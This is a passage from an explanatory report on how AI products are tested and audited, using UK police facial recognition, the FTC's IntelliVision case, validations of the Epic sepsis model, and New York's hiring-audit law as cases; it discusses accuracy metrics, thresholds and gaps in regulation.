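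At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman. The exact ratio means little, because the figure for white women probably comes from a single search, but the gap is plainly real. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches but made another inequality more visible. The software then found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

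A false match harms people in the database, who may become suspects. NPL found that most wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search image. It also pointed out that the demographic mix of the people police search for can affect the mix of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does.

The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. If its photographs are similar, each search should return about 100 times as many wrong candidates on average. Even at 0.85, that would be roughly one wrong candidate for every five searches.

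Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

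At the official rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have reduced the number of searches that returned a potential match by about 10,500 a month. It is unknown how many of those potential matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Either most of the potential matches lost in police searches were wrong, or the images from real investigations were so poor that even correct matches scored low. The laboratory test cannot show which explanation is right, because it used good photographs.

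The Home Office would not disclose the threshold in use. But its *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting, and in NPL's table the rate exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the Home Office was quoting that table, the police were using a threshold at which the bias was already large. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

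The public waited more than a year for the results. An official timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Police* shows that ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until that December. Even the data protection regulator had heard only the week before, which ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing. NPL was independent of the supplier and did a thorough job, but its customer, the Home Office, decided when anyone else could read the results, whereas NIST's entrants agree to publication before they know their scores.

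After publication, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, and police reissued their guidance that officers must check every match. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026 the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The unsuitable uploads lend some support to the idea that poor images explain part of the lost leads. The investigators' misunderstanding weakens the argument that human checks make the algorithm's bias harmless.

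The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a law to require independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. Forces can start using IDEMIA's replacement algorithm in 2027. The Home Office now calls the algorithm "without bias", though a year earlier it said, more carefully, that police could use it at settings with no significant demographic variation.

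### What trials on the street can count

NPL has since run the same kind of test on another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. NPL also examined a threshold of 50, but the summary does not include the same finding for it. These thresholds are not comparable with NEC's 0.6, so a police force that changes supplier has to learn again which settings are safe.

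Police trials without volunteers can measure false alerts but not missed matches. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false alert rate was very low, but nobody knows whether the system missed any wanted people, or how many, because the police had no record of who was in the crowd. A system disconnected from the watch list would also have produced no arrests. NPL's badges and barcodes made its test more artificial but allowed it to count the misses.

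### IntelliVision: checking a claim after sale

A public test also helps regulators challenge suppliers' advertising. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the software company IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The article adds that NIST's results undermined the company's claims.

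The FTC's task was fairly easy because it alleged that IntelliVision lacked support for its claims, which is simpler to show than exactly how biased the software was. NIST had already ranked the competitors, and in 2019 it had measured demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms. Without that work, a claim like "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" would have been hard to check.

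The case ended in a settlement. The final order of January 2025 forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance for different groups. The company may claim that its software is free of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing", according to the proposed terms quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The order leaves open which metric, threshold and images would count as reliable. If a supplier publishes no accuracy figure, the FTC has no claim of this kind to challenge, however poor the product.

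### Public money, still images and submitted software

The industry's rankings depend on the budget and computers of one agency, NIST. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* lists a report that NIST paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade. A supplier with a new product could presumably wait a few months, but a longer pause would leave buyers with old results or the suppliers' own test results. Entry fees would protect the laboratory from budget cuts but make it depend on the suppliers it tests, as notified bodies depend on their clients.

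NIST's best-known results come from visa photographs, border images and police portraits. They should predict performance well at a passport gate, but much less well on a crowded pavement. NIST evidently sees the difference, since it set up a separate test for faces in video. According to its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST accepted entries to that test only during fixed periods and sent developers report cards after the first phase. Video needs its own images and labels, so testing each new use adds to public spending.

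The software a developer sends to NIST may also differ from what it sells. Without breaking any rule, a company can enter its newest and slowest version while its customers run an older one on cheaper computers. This is a particular problem for live recognition, where the software must process faces as quickly as people pass the camera. In London, NPL could not loosen the face detection settings as far as it might have liked because the police's servers would have fallen behind.

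NPL avoided much of this difficulty by testing the versions that police used. When the Home Office replaced the Cognitec algorithm, it compared the bidders' software in its own test environment before choosing one, and NPL then tested the winner. A large government department can afford such tests, but a shop that wants to recognise shoplifters probably can't, and will have to rely on the NIST ranking and on the supplier's word that it is selling the software NIST tested.

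## Medical AI: suppliers' figures against tests in hospitals

No public laboratory ranks medical AI the way NIST ranks face recognition. The supplier usually designs the study, finds the hospitals that provide the data and calculates the results. A regulator then reads the report, though for some products nobody outside the company does.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure of the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The supplier shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that this procedure does not require a prospective test, which follows new patients according to a plan made beforehand. Many suppliers instead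 test their software on old records (a retrospective test), and some report no clinical test.

A supplier that follows a standard on the FDA's published list of recognised standards can submit a declaration of conformity instead of full test records on the matters the standard covers, though the FDA can still ask for the records. This arrangement works well for electrical safety, where a laboratory can measure leakage current in the same way on almost any device. For software, the main recognised standards cover risk management and how a company develops and maintains its code. As with ISO/IEC 42001, following them does not show how accurate the program is.

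The FDA addresses performance more directly through "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device. For example, its rule for software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue requires a test protocol written in advance, an appropriate measure of effectiveness, and enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each. The supplier proposes the measure, the scans and the pass mark, none of which the rule specifies, and FDA staff decide whether they are good enough.

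Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has had its own FDA category since 2024, when the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore. The authorisation set specific requirements for the period after sale, according to *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. In April 2026 the agency cleared a program from Bayesian Health as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore. The clearance documents (FDA, 2026) list some large differences between the two programs.

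| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis, with a blood culture ordered | Any adult in emergency or acute care |
| Timing | One prediction | A new prediction within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | 22 measurements and the culture order | 115 items, including medications and requests for specialists |
| Not validated for | Intensive care, labour and delivery, among others | Children, maternity patients, very recent surgery, unstabilised trauma |

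A doctor can infer little about the Bayesian program from a good result for ImmunoScore, because finding sepsis among patients already suspected of having it is a different task from finding it among everyone in the hospital. The FDA evidently wanted more than a comparison on paper. According to MedCity News's *Artificial Intelligence* coverage, Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, described years of work with the agency on reliable definitions of sepsis, tests in different hospitals, and the risks of missed cases and too many alerts. Bayesian and the FDA therefore settled much of the specification between themselves, during the review of a single product.

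Some software needs no review. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of the conditions explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
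- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA doesn't generally count routine, intermittent vital signs as an excluded signal. A supplier of sepsis software could therefore argue that its product meets the first three conditions, and the dispute would be about whether a busy nurse can check the reasoning behind a score in practice. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, many sepsis tools have run in hospitals as general decision support without any FDA review.

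### Notified bodies and public summaries

The EU leaves less room for this. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and for that class and above a notified body must assess the manufacturer, whatever standards the manufacturer has followed. The notified body reviews the quality system and the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's evidence that the product works) and carries out regular audits. As under the AI Act, it normally reads the supplier's study instead of running its own, and the supplier chooses and pays the notified body. The FDA also charges fees, but an American supplier cannot choose another regulator.

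The American system is easier for outsiders to study than the EU's, because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each clearance. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices. In 2021 Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the FDA summaries for 130 AI devices. The suppliers of 126 reported only retrospective studies, and 93 of the devices had no publicly reported test at more than one site.

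Lee and colleagues investigated whether AI devices cleared without reported clinical validation are more likely to be recalled. In November 2024 they matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, and 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if 4 in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10 in 100 of the others would be.

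This is a correlation, and recalls are an imperfect measure of accuracy. About 60% of them concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, while others had causes, such as physical hazards, that a study of diagnostic accuracy might not reveal. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault could count several times. They relied on public summaries, which may omit tests that the FDA saw. They also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, although an update is the obvious way to repair a bad model. Recall counts also miss inaccurate models whose errors no one has noticed.

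Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors press such companies to launch quickly, but larger sales and better record-keeping could produce the same pattern. The link between recalls and validation may also be weaker than it looks. In a similar set of 903 devices, those with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate about 1.4 times that of devices with published studies, but the uncertainty range (0.84 to 3.52) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers.

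### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Hospital researchers have produced better evidence by testing products on their own patients. The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it without FDA clearance. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it calculated a score from 0 to 100 using weighted items from the patient's record, including any antibiotics ordered.

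Epic's own documents put the model's area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

Here *S*₁ is the score of the patient with sepsis and *S*₀ is the score of the patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

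In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the sepsis model. They used 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis. It therefore identified 33% of the stays with sepsis.

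A sepsis alert helps most when clinicians would otherwise treat the patient late. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis. Based on figures in Healthcare Innovation, it missed roughly 680 other such patients, so it found about a fifth of those it could have helped most. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

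Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team willing to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the gap in AUC, because the AUC is calculated by comparing patients' scores without a threshold.

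Some of Epic's other points were stronger. It said that clinicians might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. A mediocre model can save lives if it prompts staff to look again at the right patient, but this association does not establish that the alerts caused the reduction. Epic also denied keeping the model secret, since customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. That helped customers with data scientists, but outside researchers had no such access.

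Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities.

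### Definition, time window and hospital

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of timing. It used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, took each patient's highest score within a time window, and varied only when the window ended.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
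|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The difference of 0.25 between the first two rows is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and those from 2021. A supplier could report any of the three AUCs truthfully. Only the last measures what a hospital wants from an early warning, because an alert adds no new information once a doctor has ordered a blood culture or antibiotics. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

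The model could use some of those orders as clues, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) suggests. This explains only part of its lower accuracy before clinicians suspect sepsis, because a model also has less information of every kind earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the formal criteria to the first sign of suspicion, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model came from the harder task and about 0.06 from reliance on what clinicians had already done.

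The performance of Epic's sepsis model varies between hospitals about as much as Epic's figures differ from Michigan's. When researchers later ran the same version of the model in four American health systems, with one definition of sepsis and one time window, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results from more than 900,000 patients and obtained an average AUC of 0.65, but almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide for any particular hospital. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

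*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's alerts in Houston caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no advance warning.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the definition of sepsis. That would be hard to do, because each definition puts the onset at a different moment and so also changes the time window. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributes to the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, but either the time window or the hospital could account for most of it without any false reporting by Epic.

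### A better model with the same local problem

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that didn't exist when the original was developed. The Michigan study may not have prompted the improvement, since Epic says it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, so a hospital reading about the new version could easily have been running the old one.

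*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. The study then looked for the score at which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
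|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time an outside audit would have confirmed the supplier's figures. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores produced before clinicians acted, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

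The Michigan hospital still could not have used the claim to choose an alert threshold. If its staff had copied Cleveland's threshold of 35, they would have caught fewer than 60% of their sepsis cases, and they could not have worked out how many fewer from the AUC. Cleveland had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer in Cleveland, as in the earlier screening example. The researchers think the model does better with patients who arrive with an infection than with those who develop one during a long and complicated stay. Large specialist hospitals like Michigan's have more patients in the second group. They also have more scores per patient (a median of 93 in Michigan and 11 in Cleveland), so a patient without sepsis has more chances to set off a false alert.

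The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The results also depended on how the researchers counted alerts. At Emory, a quarter of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But staff responding to every alert would have had to check 22 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

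The criteria for sepsis create another problem, whichever metric is used. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked counted as not having it. Staff were also already receiving the new model's alerts, so an alert could prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. The rate of sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small.

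### Shared tests for health AI

Suppliers and hospitals could avoid much duplicated work if one body tested every product on the same hidden data. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, worked on such a scheme with the World Health Organization. Under ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), a supplier would submit its trained model to a shared platform without having to reveal how the model works. The platform would then run the model on hidden data and calculate the metrics.

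The ITU document sensibly warns organisers about leaderboard probing, in which entrants tune their systems through repeated submissions, a practice NIST tries to slow down. It also warns that tests need new data regularly, because old tests stop revealing faults, and that a metric may hide a model's confident errors. But the document is only guidance, and it leaves the choice of metrics to a companion volume.

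Medical data are harder to share than photographs of faces because they reflect where they were collected. Images from a scanner carry traces of the machine that made them, and a model trained on one hospital's images may fail on another's. A platform can deal with this by collecting images from several makes of scanner. Sepsis data reflect the habits of the staff: which tests they order, how soon they order them, and when they enter the results. Testing a model on records withheld from the supplier at ten hospitals would expose exaggerated figures, but the model could still perform worse than expected at an eleventh.

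American researchers made a similar proposal in JAMA in December 2023. Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues, including two federal health officials, called for a national network of health AI assurance laboratories to test products for hospitals and suppliers. The Coalition for Health AI, an association whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, planned to certify the laboratories. The network would have helped hospitals that cannot afford data scientists, and a supplier could have had one good test done instead of answering every customer separately.

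Critics, including some Republican members of Congress, objected that big hospitals and technology companies would be judging products that competed with their own. Start-ups worried about another cost before they could sell anything. These concerns are reasonable, and strict conflict-of-interest rules might address the one about who runs a laboratory. A harder objection to answer is that a laboratory's partner hospitals may not resemble the buyer's. In 2025 the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from the coalition, which had by then turned to other work, such as guidance for hospitals. The network has not become a compulsory part of American device regulation, and Bayesian's sepsis program went through ordinary FDA review in 2026.

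### What a hospital has to repeat

For sepsis models, the second premise, that test results predict results in use, is only partly true. A standard could define sepsis and require suppliers to count only scores produced before clinicians act and to report results per patient and per alert. That would have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. But no central standard can set a threshold that is right for both Michigan and Cleveland, and even an honest test elsewhere will not show how many alerts a hospital's own nurses will receive.

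A hospital can find this out by running the model silently for a while. The software calculates scores for current patients but shows them to nobody, so the alerts cannot influence treatment. Staff then compare the scores with what happened to the patients, choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts, and repeat the test after a major update. This is a second-party test, because the hospital is the product's user. It has a strong reason to find faults before relying on the product, but perhaps less reason to publish them.

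Some companies sell tools for testing AI products in hospitals. *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab*, a supplier's account of its own product in a UK government collection, describes a way for hospitals to compare AI products on their own scans without technical expertise. Before it buys, the hospital still needs the AI suppliers to provide results on those scans, which Aival reports they are willing to do when a customer asks. A careful hospital would send the scans without the diagnoses, so that the suppliers could not adjust their results to match.

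Small hospitals have a statistical problem as well as a financial one. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 cases of sepsis.

MetroHealth, with over 100,000 encounters a year, would collect these in about two months. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year, 3% of them with sepsis, would need two and a half years, and Epic might have replaced the model by then. It would do better to combine its results with those of similar hospitals that use the same version. It can still count its own alerts within a few weeks, which is long enough to find out if a threshold set elsewhere is flagging half the patients on a ward.

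## New York's hiring law: a fixed metric and a compulsory auditor

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year, normally on data about real applicants. The city prescribes the metric, which compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races but does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. The employer must publish the result.

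### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to tools that employers or employment agencies use to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion, mostly for jobs tied to an office in the city. It covers programs used only to choose whom to interview, even if a person makes the final choice, but not programs that search for people who have not applied.

The tool must also use machine learning or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally, even though the score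 may rule out the same applicants in both cases.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not approve auditors. Employers must tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it, but they do not have to offer a human alternative. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and enforcement began in July 2023.

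### How to calculate the impact ratio

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward or receive a given classification. The metric is then

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

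Many employers compare the result with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidance quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The rule generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. At 0.75, the tool in the example would fall below that threshold.

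New York's law has no such pass mark. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action in response to the result. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, though that use could still violate other laws against discrimination.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This causes trouble when an employer interviews far fewer than half of its applicants, such as only the 20 highest scorers from a pool of 100 men and 100 women.

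| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 20 | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The law requires the employer to publish the ratio of 1.00. Before the rule was final, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this metric cannot reliably detect bias, because it does not compare the groups over the whole range of scores. They made the same objection to an earlier draft, which compared average scores. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits, but the table supports their argument. Requiring employers to report the ratio at their real cut-off would solve much of the problem.

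Small groups create the opposite problem, because chance alone can produce a low ratio. In one of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The ratio of those rates is 0.33, but one more high-scoring woman would raise it to 0.44. A fair tool that selects half of all applicants has about a 13% chance of selecting 7 or fewer from a group of 20, which gives a ratio of 0.7 or less compared with a group selected at 50%. With a dozen groups of that size, the chance of at least one such result is about 80%. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the rule does not require them to report margins of error for the rest.

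### A coin toss would do well

The impact ratio does not measure job performance. An employer that tossed a coin for each of 10,000 applicants would get impact ratios close to 1 while hiring no better than chance. One submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences in scores between groups.

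A low ratio may have a legitimate explanation. A programming test might have a ratio of 0.7 because fewer applicants from one group have had the chance to learn programming, and the test might still identify the people who can do the job. US employers can sometimes justify such a test if they can show evidence that it suits the work. The city could have required auditors to report how well scores predict later performance, but that would be harder to measure because an employer only sees the job performance of the people it hires.

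The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested the age discrimination claim against Workday's hiring software. It does not compare the tool with the people it replaces either. In DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), which collects comments on the draft rule, one commenter complained that recruiters spend ten seconds on a CV and leave no record of their reasons. If those recruiters had an impact ratio of 0.6, a tool at 0.75 would be an improvement, but applicants have no way of knowing this.

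### Whose applicants count

The rule specifies the formula much more strictly than the data. An audit should normally use historical data from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their data. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and does not require the employers to have been hiring for similar jobs. The table shows what can happen when a large employer and a small one pool their data.

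| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 240 of 500 (48%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.92 |

Employer B may publish the 0.92 figure, even though women who apply there are half as likely as men to move forward. Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose one employer selects 60% of both its 100 male and its 20 female applicants, and another selects 20% of both its 20 male and its 100 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, yet their pooled ratio is 0.50 because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

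An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined what counts as significant or what the test data should look like. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number function and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits like these provide no evidence about how the tool treats real people.

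Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Auditors may not guess it, so they report how many people are missing and leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

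The lower limit assumes that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group being measured and that the tool rejected them all. In the rule's main example, the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women, and 250 other applicants are missing group data. The published ratio for women is 0.98 and could fall to 0.81 at worst, so the missing data hardly matter. But the tool selected 18 of 41 Native Americans, and their ratio could fall from 0.85 to 0.12.

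These are extreme cases. In real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the formula has produced inconsistent results. Dividing by the highest rate can never give a ratio above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found one in 54% of audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

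### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ among employers such as restaurants and warehouses.

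An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden an unfavourable audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

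Employers with good audit results were probably more likely to publish them. Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, but people in the audit business interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

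Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. If the city counts one violation a day, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer with a low ratio thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that. Its expected cost of not publishing is about $11,000. If publishing would add one percentage point to its risk of losing a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost of obeying the law is $50,000. These probabilities are invented, but an employer's lawyer could easily arrive at similar ones.

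Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier 2%, which was a share of individual ratios, and small groups will produce some low ratios by chance. The researchers found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year.

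### What auditors could get away with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. Vendors often resisted handing over data because the law binds the employer, not the tool's developer. One auditor said the guidance includes so little about sampling that a dishonest firm could easily pick the rows of a dataset that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women, because that is roughly the split in the US population.

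Some early audits came from another department of the employer's organisation, which the rule forbids. Auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise clients they were auditing, an independence problem that also arises outside New York. The law did give some companies a reason to document their hiring tools for the first time and to let more staff discuss them.

### The Comptroller's review

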